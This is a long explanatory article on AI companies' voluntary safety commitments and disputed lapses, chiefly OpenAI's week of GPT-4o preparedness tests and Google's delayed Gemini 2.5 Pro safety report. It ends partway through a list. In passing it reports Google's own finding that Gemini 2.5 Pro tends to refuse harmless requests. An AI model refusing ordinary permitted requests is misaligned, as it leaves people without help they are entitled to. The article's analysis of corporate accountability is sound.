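# Broken and unmet safety commitments by AI developers

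## The promises, and what counts as breaking one

AI developers are the companies that build large AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, many have publicly promised to test new models for dangers and publish the results, to mark AI-made images so that people can recognise them, and to keep their products from generating sexual images of children. They made some of these promises to governments, some to charities, and others in policy documents on their own websites. No law required the promises at the time, so they are called voluntary commitments. Developers have kept some of them late, only in part, or not at all. People often dispute whether a particular lapse broke a promise, and the answer tends to depend on details of wording and date.

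### The main commitments

The first large set came from the White House. On 21 July 2023, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, President Joe Biden convened seven companies to announce commitments that his administration had secured from them. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments:

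1. red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses;
2. sharing information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to copy a model;
4. rewarding outsiders who report flaws;
5. marking AI-made audio and images;
6. reporting publicly on what models can do and where they fail;
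7. research on risks to society;
8. building AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope" and to include in them the safety evaluations they had conducted. They set no deadline for these reports. The commitments took effect immediately, and the companies intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

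Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

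The wording of the commitments changed between July and September. In July, any commitment that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the comparison was with the company's own best model instead. If a company's best model is well behind GPT-4 and it releases a better one that still trails GPT-4, it owes a report only under the September wording. The September text also softened the red-teaming commitment, so that companies had to attend to dangers such as biological weapons or self-copying only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Neither document lists its signatories or has a clause on whether the new wording replaced the old for the first seven companies.

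The next promise is harder to define. On 2 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the heads of AI companies to discuss safety testing. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, the British prime minister, Sunak (2023), announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

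The published statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. It does not require any company to hand over a model and sets no deadline for doing so. Its only timetable applied to the British government, whose new AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, since 2025 the AI Security Institute) was to have its tests ready for the next generation of models.

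On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on foreign and defence policy, technology companies announced an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* names twenty signatories: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Arm, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection, LinkedIn, McAfee, Meta, Microsoft, Nota, OpenAI, Snap, Stability AI, TikTok, Trend Micro, Truepic and X. The Munich Security Conference later counted 27. The companies made the pledge to the public at large. The text, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), commits them to eight steps "through 2024" but sets no deadline for completing them. Several steps open with a cautious verb, such as "supporting", "working toward" or "seeking to". The accord does not cover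 research models or models mainly for business customers.

Two months later, companies made promises to two nonprofits. Thorn, which builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology, wrote a set of child safety principles with some of the companies. Ten companies adopted the principles on 23 April 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists all ten, but Thorn's announcement on the same day (Thorn, 2024) omits Amazon. An updated version from Thorn (2024) includes Amazon and Invoke, which joined in July.

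These principles are more direct than the Munich steps. The companies agreed to detect and remove abuse material from their training data, test whether their models can produce it, and assess models before hosting them. Each company also agreed to publish progress updates, though nobody set a date for the first one.

Of all these joint promises, only the one from the AI summit in Seoul had a firm deadline for every signatory. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute,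 xAI and Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, had signed up by 7 February 2025, the week before the French summit.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies must set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable. They also make one of the strongest promises in any of these texts, which is that "in the extreme" they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Their approaches "may evolve", provided that they explain the changes, with reasons, in public updates.

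Some developers had started writing safety frameworks before Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research nonprofit that helped originate the idea, dates the first framework to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025. A company publishes its framework without co-signatories and usually without a named addressee. The commitments vary in firmness. OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy models with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Meta wrote that it will stop developing a model if it finds a critical risk that it cannot mitigate. xAI described procedures that it "may utilize". All twelve frameworks provide for later updates.

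California law now requires the largest developers to follow their frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The developer may still change its framework but must publish a justification for any material change within thirty days, as Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025) notes.

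It is unclear whether SB 53 also ended any of the White House commitments. The companies meant them to last until there was regulation on substantially the same issues, and the text does not specify whether one state's law is enough.

### Breach, shortfall and withdrawal

People use "broken promise" for several different things. A breach is conduct that contradicts the wording of a commitment in force at the time. A shortfall is late, partial or minimal performance that leaves the stated purpose of a commitment unmet, whether or not it contradicts the wording. Missing a written deadline by a year is both a breach and a shortfall. A withdrawal happens when a developer removes or weakens a commitment, so that later conduct that would have contradicted the original no longer counts as a breach.

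Six questions help to tell them apart.

1. Is there a published text? Sunak's speech and the Bletchley statement describe the same meeting and differ on what the companies owe. A spoken assurance can be a real promise, but its terms are much harder to fix.
2. Who promised what to whom? xAI never joined the White House commitments, so it cannot have breached them. At Seoul, however, it affirmed a shorter version of the same duty to report on models.
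3. Did the condition that triggers the duty occur? A pledge about "significant" models, or about models past a risk threshold, asks nothing of a company until it has one.
4. Had the deadline passed? The Seoul commitments have one for frameworks. The White House text has none for reports.
5. Which version was in force that day? A model released in August 2023 and one released in October 2023 may fall under different scope clauses, even at the same company.
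6. Can outsiders see the evidence? If they cannot, the honest finding may be that nobody outside the company knows.

A charge of breach requires a clear answer to each question. If an answer is missing, the charge may still be a fair complaint about shortfall or withdrawal, or it may remain an allegation.

### One promise, four sets of facts

Suppose a developer states on its website, "We will publish test results for significant new models." On 1 June it releases a model to the public.

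In one version of events, the report appears on 6 July, five weeks after launch. The developer has not contradicted its promise, because the sentence contains no deadline. The delay is still a shortfall, at least if the point of publishing was to let people judge the model's dangers before relying on it, since they spent five weeks without the report. The word "new" arguably implies a time limit, because results for a model that its maker has already replaced are no longer results for a new model. That reading is reasonable and would make a two-year delay a breach, but applying it to five weeks is a stretch. If the developer had written "with each release", it would have been in breach by the evening of 1 June. SB 53 closes this gap for the transparency reports it requires, which developers must publish at or before deployment, according to the National Law Review.

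Now suppose that the developer never publishes results and explains that the model was "experimental". The dispute is then over whether the promise applied at all, which depends on whether the model was significant and new. Calling it experimental settles neither question. If millions of people could use the model, and it clearly outperformed the one before, most readers would call it significant whatever its maker called it, and the silence would be a breach. The developer could reasonably reply that it released an unfinished model to learn from users and would have reported on the finished one. That reply is convincing if only a few hundred invited testers had access. The White House commitment applies to "public releases", so wide availability counts against the excuse, while the Munich accord expressly excludes models and demos "intended for research purposes".

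A developer might also delete the sentence on 31 May. The promise is then no longer in force on release day, so the developer has withdrawn it rather than broken it by staying silent. The timing looks bad and may reveal a good deal about why the developer made the change, but it is still a withdrawal. Deleting the sentence on 2 June would be different, because the duty would already have arisen on 1 June. In both cases, outsiders can establish the sequence only if somebody kept a dated copy of the page.

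In the last version, the developer ran every test and kept the results to itself. It did the expensive part of the work and may well have made the model safer, but it had promised to publish. If it has decided not to, it is in breach. If it has merely not got round to it, it is not yet in breach, because the promise set no deadline, as with the late report. If the promise had been "We will test significant new models", the same conduct would have kept it in full. A reader of the website sees no report in either case, and so cannot tell whether a company tested in private or did not test at all.

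### Who may release a developer from a promise

Classifying an act as a withdrawal, as with the deleted sentence, means only that a developer removed a pledge. The definitions don't settle whether the developer had a right to remove it, and there are two main views on this.

On one view, only the party that received a promise can release the promisor from it. This is close to how philosophers ordinarily understand promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that a promise creates a duty to particular people, unlike the duty not to harm, which everyone owes to everyone. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that the promisee gains a "temporary authority" over the promisor's will in the matter. The philosopher David Owens develops the same idea with the example of a lift home. Once you have promised me one, I have the right to require you to drive me,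 and I would not have that right if you could cancel the promise by changing your mind. By the same reasoning, a company that made a promise to the White House or to Thorn cannot release itself by editing a web page.

It is hard to identify the promisee of an AI pledge, and therefore who could release a company from it. The administration that secured the White House commitments has left office. Its successor may have inherited the power to release the companies, or the promise may have been to the public, in which case nobody is in a position to release them. The child safety principles were promised to the two nonprofits, but they protect children, and it is not obvious that Thorn could waive the pledge on the children's behalf. A framework on a company's website may have no promisee at all.

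The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) takes seriously the possibility that the recipient of a promise cannot always release the person who made it. He imagines a manager who promises to fire an employee if the employee is inexcusably late once more to an important meeting. The promise would be pointless if the employee could release the manager after arriving late. A pledge to halt development when risks become too high is similar in that its value depends on its holding when people want to be rid of it. A government eager for faster progress might gladly release a developer from such a pledge. If Pruss is right, even the government's release might not be enough, and a developer that wants to release itself has a still weaker case.

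The opposing view is that a published policy states a present intention, which the company may revise. This view can draw on *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (Owens 2016), which describes promising as communicating the intention of "hereby undertaking an obligation". Someone who announces a plan to go to the gym on Tuesday has not done that, and wrongs nobody by staying at home. Defenders of revisable policies can also point out that all twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, so readers had notice from the start. Finally, they can argue that the science of testing AI models is young, and that a company that could never amend its thresholds would have to keep following bad ones or would avoid writing any down.

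These are good arguments for a right to revise, but they don't justify every revision. A clause that allows updates as knowledge improves does not obviously cover a change made because the old rule has become inconvenient. Many of the texts also use the word "commit", which suggests more than a passing intention. Under one family of theories in the Stanford encyclopedia's survey, an obligation can come from the expectations a speaker creates. A company creates such expectations when it invites governments and customers to rely on its policy. Their strength depends on what the company told people about revision, and a change made with notice and reasons disappoints them less than a silent one.

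The first view fits the White House commitments and the child safety principles better, because the companies made those promises to someone who had asked for them. The second fits a framework that a company published on its own initiative. Frameworks from Seoul signatories lie in between. Those companies told two governments that they would set thresholds, act on them and publicly explain any change of approach. They may therefore revise their frameworks, but a signatory that weakens its framework without giving reasons breaches the Seoul text, whichever view one takes of the framework itself. SB 53 similarly lets companies revise their frameworks but legally requires them to explain the changes.

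### Why vague wording cuts both ways

To prove a breach, a critic has to show that a company did something the wording rules out, and much of the wording rules out very little. In the White House text, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Abolishing the team would presumably break this commitment, but a company that cut it by a third, or moved it under the head of product, could argue that the remaining staff had all the power they needed, and a critic could not use the text to refute this. The Munich signatories promised to be "seeking to detect" deceptive content on their platforms. The accord does not specify how hard they had to look, so a company that looked and found nothing has kept its word.

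The same vagueness hurts a company that has done the work. If the text does not define an empowered team, no budget or headcount can prove that a company has one. When Wang and colleagues tried to score companies on the White House commitments, they found that the text gave no "decidable criteria" for whether a company had done enough. They had to break the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators of their own, so their scores depend partly on choices that no company had agreed to.

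They could also assess only what companies had chosen to disclose. A zero means that they found no sufficient public document, and they acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing proof. Only the commitment on public reporting required publication, and the White House set up no mechanism for monitoring the rest. Companies have decent reasons to keep some information private. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help people steal them, and the Seoul text allows signatories to withhold information where disclosure would increase risk. But when companies publish only general assurances, outsiders can't tell whether their security is excellent or almost nonexistent.

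## OpenAI's GPT-4o launch and the week of safety tests

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with speech and images as well as text. Two months later the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic dangers into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. OpenAI confirmed that the tests took a week but denied cutting corners. The dispute is over whether a week was enough and whether any of OpenAI's commitments required more time.

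### What OpenAI had promised

In July 2023, OpenAI committed to the White House that its own staff and outside experts would red-team major new models, and that it would report on significant releases. The commitments set no minimum length for the testing.

That December, OpenAI added a much more detailed promise of its own. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. OpenAI promised to rate its models as low, medium, high or critical in every category, both without and with safeguards. The rating with safeguards determines whether OpenAI can release a model: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed."

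OpenAI wrote that it would repeat these tests before, during and after training, often enough to notice any real change in a model's abilities. It would also test versions fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular kinds of misuse, so that the ratings reflected the worst case it knew of.

OpenAI planned to put the ratings in a Scorecard, one of three sections of a public "living document". It described the Scorecard as the section "in which we will indicate our current assessments" of risk, and promised to update it regularly. The December edition has only a template with invented ratings. It does not explicitly state that OpenAI will publish the real ones, either when it launches a model or at any other time.

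An internal Safety Advisory Group was to review the results, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could overrule them. Independent auditors were to check the ratings, though the company chose how often. The framework also called for yearly safety drills, partly to see how the process held up under "the pressures of our business or our culture". The GPT-4o launch was the first major test of the process under those pressures.

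### The launch timetable

Much of the chronology comes from OpenAI. The company published a statement on its safety practices eight days after the launch (OpenAI, 2024) and later described the work of its outside testers in the GPT-4o system card, the model's full safety report. The Post's article, which the Sun Journal also printed, draws on three anonymous people, an unnamed representative of OpenAI's preparedness team and a company spokesperson. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, a Fortune article by Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), adds details from current and former employees and others close to the company, all anonymous.

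| When, in 2024 | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red-teamers start work on successive versions of the model | OpenAI, in the system card |
| April | The preparedness team and company leaders agree on a fallback plan | The unnamed team representative |
| A few weeks before launch | The team holds dry runs and books human evaluators in several cities | The unnamed team representative |
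| Before the framework tests begin | OpenAI invites staff to a launch party | The Post, which quotes an anonymous source on it |
| Shortly before launch | The team runs the framework tests in about a week | The team representative and anonymous sources |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | Public event |
| 21 May | OpenAI announces that it will need to allow more time for testing | OpenAI, publicly |
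| Late June | The outside red-teamers finish | OpenAI, in the system card |
| July | The Post publishes its report, with a reply from OpenAI | Public event |

The system card covers testing up to late June, so OpenAI could not have published it in that form until about six weeks after the launch.

OpenAI seems to have chosen the date because of Google's developer conference on 14 May. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI knew Google would show new AI features there and scheduled its own event for the day before to take attention away from them. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

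### Who said what about the week

The harshest criticism comes from anonymous sources. One told the Post that OpenAI had planned the after-party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The Post also reported that employees had complained about the compressed schedule, although they expected the model to pass.

Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names, though neither was describing the week of the GPT-4o tests. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, before the tests, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

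Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, was the only person to speak about the tests by name. She told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that, to comply with the White House commitments, OpenAI had tested extensively inside and outside the company and had at first held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that the voice feature was delayed until the autumn for this reason.

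The preparedness team's representative said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group beforehand that there would be little time to study the results, and had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on having evaluators ready. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

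The fallback plan makes the party invitation look less damning. If OpenAI had a tested version in reserve, it could expect to launch a model on 13 May regardless of the new test results. But the plan also confirms that the date was fixed and only the choice of model was open.

A source told Kahn and colleagues that the teams had nine days and worked more than twenty hours a day. According to this source, they pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who answered that the timing could not change. The source also said that the tests were not entirely finished or verified at launch, and that OpenAI went ahead on a preliminary assessment that the model was safe. That claim matters much more than whether the teams had seven days or nine. The team's representative had told the Post that the tests were complete. Both people spoke anonymously, and nobody has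 published the records that would show which of them is right.

The "week of safety testing" refers to the tests under the Preparedness Framework. Outside red-teamers had by then been working for around ten weeks. OpenAI counted more than 70 of them by 21 May, and the system card gives a final number above 100, from 29 countries. Their work doesn't replace a structured test of whether a model helps people build weapons, but it means the company had looked for dangers well before May.

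### The dispute over persuasion

One source told Kahn and colleagues at Fortune that, after the launch, a safety researcher at OpenAI found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's limit for persuasion. OpenAI had rated the model "medium", and the researcher told coworkers that it might be "high". The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of this timeline, and Kahn and colleagues wrote that several sources had confirmed aspects of it.

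The framework rates a model's persuasion as medium if it is about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person, and high if it matches a "country-wide change agent", a figure who could sway a national election. It is hard to see how any test could directly show that a model had reached the high level, and OpenAI itself called its thresholds "speculative".

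OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely. OpenAI may well be right about the flaw, but it did not give Fortune's readers enough detail to check. Its argument about safe use is weaker, because people don't necessarily notice or report that a chatbot has talked them into something.

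Even if the researcher was right, the launch itself did not clearly break the deployment rule, because the rule depends on a model's score and the score on 13 May was medium. The case for a breach is stronger for the period after the launch, because the framework also says that OpenAI "will not continue with deployment" of a model that reaches high risk until safeguards bring the rating down. If OpenAI had accepted the new result, it would have had to add safeguards or withdraw the model. It rejected the result, and its own rules let it make that judgement. An independent audit could have resolved the disagreement, but the framework did not require one at any particular time.

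### Three charges against OpenAI

Critics treat three complaints about GPT-4o as one: that OpenAI tested it too briefly, published no scorecard at launch, and released the full report late. Applying the six questions for identifying a breach gives a different result for each complaint.

OpenAI plainly made the commitments, and their text is published. It is debatable whether GPT-4o was powerful enough to fall under the July 2023 version of the White House commitments, but Held answered as though it was, and the framework applied in any case. Both texts called for testing before release but did not require a particular number of days, so a hurried week does not contradict them. The case for a breach is much stronger if the tests were unfinished, as Fortune's source claimed, because a model without a final score has not clearly met the condition for deployment. Outsiders cannot check that claim.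 They can say that OpenAI fell short, because the framework existed to let evidence govern releases, and the company's own representative conceded that the hurried week was a poor way to gather it.

OpenAI did not publish a Scorecard when it launched GPT-4o. It announced only that the model did not score above medium in any category, so readers could not tell whether it scored low or medium on, say, biological weapons. The promise to maintain a Scorecard was in force, and the release was an obvious occasion to fill it in. OpenAI had made the Scorecard part of a public document, so the natural reading is that updating it means publishing it. The company could answer that the framework's section on internal visibility mentions only the board and staff, and that "regularly updated" sets no deadline. That answer is unpersuasive, because OpenAI had shown the public a template five months earlier,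 but it makes a breach doubtful enough that the omission is better described as a shortfall.

OpenAI did not break its promise to publish reports, because the White House commitments set no deadline and the company eventually published the system card. But users went at least six weeks without the full account of the tests. OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for part of the delay, since outside testers were still working and the voice feature was not yet out. It could have published what it knew about the features already available and added the rest later.

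### Does the final model need its own tests?

Short final tests can be defensible, though that does not justify everything about this launch. A model from late in training closely resembles the finished one, so if testers examine the earlier version without time pressure and find it far below a danger threshold, a small further improvement is unlikely to carry it over. Testers may learn more from unhurried work on a version that is 90 per cent complete than from a rushed week with the final one. Anthropic's framework relied on this kind of safety buffer, with limits set so that a model could improve somewhat between tests without becoming dangerous.

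The argument helps OpenAI, because the preparedness team had already tested an earlier version of GPT-4o. But it works only if the model is well below the limit for release, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium on persuasion, the highest rating at which it allowed itself to release a model. The last stages of training can also change a model's behaviour more than their length suggests, because developers use them to shape how it responds to people.

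Under its framework, OpenAI relied on scores for the model it was going to deploy rather than on a buffer, and its representative described preparing to start "the moment we have the model". A developer may sensibly use a buffer instead, but it should decide to do so beforehand and write down how much margin it needs.

### Shorter tests for later models

The team's representative recalled that after the GPT-4o tests, "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" On 21 May 2024, the day of the Seoul summit, OpenAI wrote that it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". Held repeated the assurance to the Post in July.

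OpenAI's next major launch was o1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, which it unveiled on 12 September. According to Kahn and colleagues, some employees thought the model was not safe enough to release, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed for speed to impress investors. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the release on the record, saying that it "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations".

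On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its newest models, citing eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a new reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week and that one current tester called the practice "reckless". If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI did not keep its assurance of the previous year that it would allow more testing time than GPT-4o got, because some testers apparently got no more.

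OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Better tools surely explain part of the drop in testing time from months to days, since a computer can put thousands of preset questions to a model overnight.

Automation saves less time on tests that depend on people. One example in the 2023 framework compares how trained biologists perform with a search engine alone and with the model as well, and software does not make the biologists work much faster. Automated tests also cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. A programme lasting a few days might have missed them.

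The Financial Times also reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions of only its older, less capable models for dangerous uses. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, another reasoning model, gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. This charge bears more directly on OpenAI's wording, because the 2023 framework said the company "will be running" its evaluations on fine-tuned versions too. That text was still in force when o1 and o3-mini came out, so skipping the tests would have been a breach. OpenAI said that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. It may also have run tests that it did not publish, so the charge remains an allegation.

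OpenAI revised the framework four days after the newspaper's story. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a "sharper focus" on particular risks, and Fortune (2025) reported that the new version dropped persuasion, the category at issue with GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version also no longer required tests of fine-tuned models.

### The schedule in court

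The GPT-4o timetable has since become part of several lawsuits. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), their complaint alleges that Altman brought the deadline forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI had done "a week of testing instead of months of testing".

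The Raine complaint contains at least one claim that goes beyond the newspaper reports. According to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, a Christian advocacy group's article summarizing the complaint, OpenAI first planned the launch for late 2024, and Altman moved it to May after learning of Google's plans. Internal planning documents could confirm or refute this. If the claim is true, OpenAI gave up months in which it could have tested the model.

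Two complaints from June 2026, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), go further in blaming Altman personally. Both allege that he overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. In the Fortune account, Murati refused the extra time. Both complaints also quote the after-party remark and attribute it to an employee. The remark comes from the anonymous source in the Post's 2024 article, so the complaints do not add a second witness.

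## Government testing before release, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI organised the tests of GPT-4o itself, chose the outsiders who took part and judged the results. Six months before the launch, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak had objected that only the companies developing new AI models were testing whether they were safe. He announced that governments and companies would from then on "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released".

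### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The weaker statement published that day also divides responsibility for testing differently. In it, governments recognise a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", both before and after deployment. Under that wording, the United States would oversee the testing of American models, and most of the leading developers are American. The UK government text preserves the responsibilities of countries where a model is used but not developed, but does not give them a right to examine it.

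According to a UK government press release on the same agreement, the participants agreed that governments should ensure that external safety testing "occurs", so that responsibility would no longer lie with the companies alone. This falls short of a company promising to hand over its next model.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports a stronger promise, in which Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before the summit to give UK AISI access to their latest models ahead of release. A separate commitment like this would explain why Sunak spoke so confidently, though it would not cover Meta, which was also at Bletchley.

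### Politico's report and the missing text

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given UK AISI this access. The Center for AI Safety, an AI risk nonprofit, summarised the findings in its newsletter, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with the institute before deployment and that only Google DeepMind had. The clearest example was Claude 3, arguably the most powerful publicly available model when Anthropic released it that March, which UK AISI was not given time to test first.

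Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He added that Anthropic was working with the institute on how governments might do it. Meta said that it is an American company and should have to follow only American rules. The newsletter objected that the United States had agreed to work with Britain on testing. Still, Meta's position fits the Bletchley statement fairly well, since it assigns each government the models developed in its own country. People at other companies worried that testers might leak trade secrets or delay launches.

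The newsletter took this as a strong sign that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers then asked where the companies had made this commitment. One suspected that the story had become distorted in retelling, and another suspected that the informal agreement was only the Bletchley session on safety testing. One of the newsletter's writers reviewed the evidence and partly conceded the point. The writer concluded that the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but that nobody could fairly accuse them of breaking a specific published promise. The newsletter changed its opening paragraph accordingly.

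The writer still found it hard to explain why, if the companies had never promised access, none of their replies to Politico disputed the promise. Their failure to do so is decent evidence that they had agreed to something, but it is not conclusive, because a company negotiating with a new government institute has good reason not to contradict the prime minister in the press. Still, a company that knows a government is counting on its cooperation and doesn't correct the misunderstanding bears some of the blame when the government is disappointed.

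Without a published text, the charge that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke a promise made at Bletchley remains an allegation. A milder complaint is easier to defend. Among other outcomes, the participants hoped for external testing before deployment, and the release of Claude 3 fell short of that, even if it violated nothing Anthropic had signed.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from release to full report

Critics had no written text to hold developers to until the Seoul commitments of May 2024. They later accused Google of breaking those commitments, although according to Politico, Google had been the only developer to let UK AISI test its models before release.

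On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and announced that it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google published no safety report with it. The announcement did not contain the word "safety", as the AI policy newsletter Transformer pointed out a few days later in *Google breaks its promises*. Google soon opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and explained on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap", according to TIME.

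On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was delayed because Google considered the release experimental. She said Google released such models in a limited way, collected feedback and improved them, and would publish a safety report at the production launch. She also said that Google had already run safety tests. Her description of a limited release is hard to reconcile with the offer of the model to every free user.

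A week after the spokesperson's statement, Google had still not published a report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, added a complaint that would continue after the report came out. Google had not answered when they asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, had evaluated the model. They had good reason to ask, because Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models.

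On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google moved the model from "experimental" to "preview" and published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. The card's numerical safety results come from automated tests comparing how often the model and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro broke Google's content rules. On text prompts, for example, violations fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google said the model's main safety limitations were its tendency to refuse harmless requests and its sometimes "preachy" tone. It listed tests for dangerous capabilities among the work done before release but gave no results, promising a separate report soon. It mentioned no outside testers.

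Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". The missing results suggested to him that Google had released its most powerful model before it finished testing, and that it might still not have finished. He also considered the less damaging possibility that Google had the results but now published them only once a model reached all its users. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The company said it would publish a more detailed technical report once for each family of models.

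The results for dangerous capabilities came on 28 April, 34 days after the release, in an updated card of 17 pages. Google's safety framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Well below each level Google places an alert threshold, which works as an early warning. In the edition of 9 May, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has results for four areas:

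- On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model produced detailed technical knowledge but did not consistently get a user past the hardest steps.
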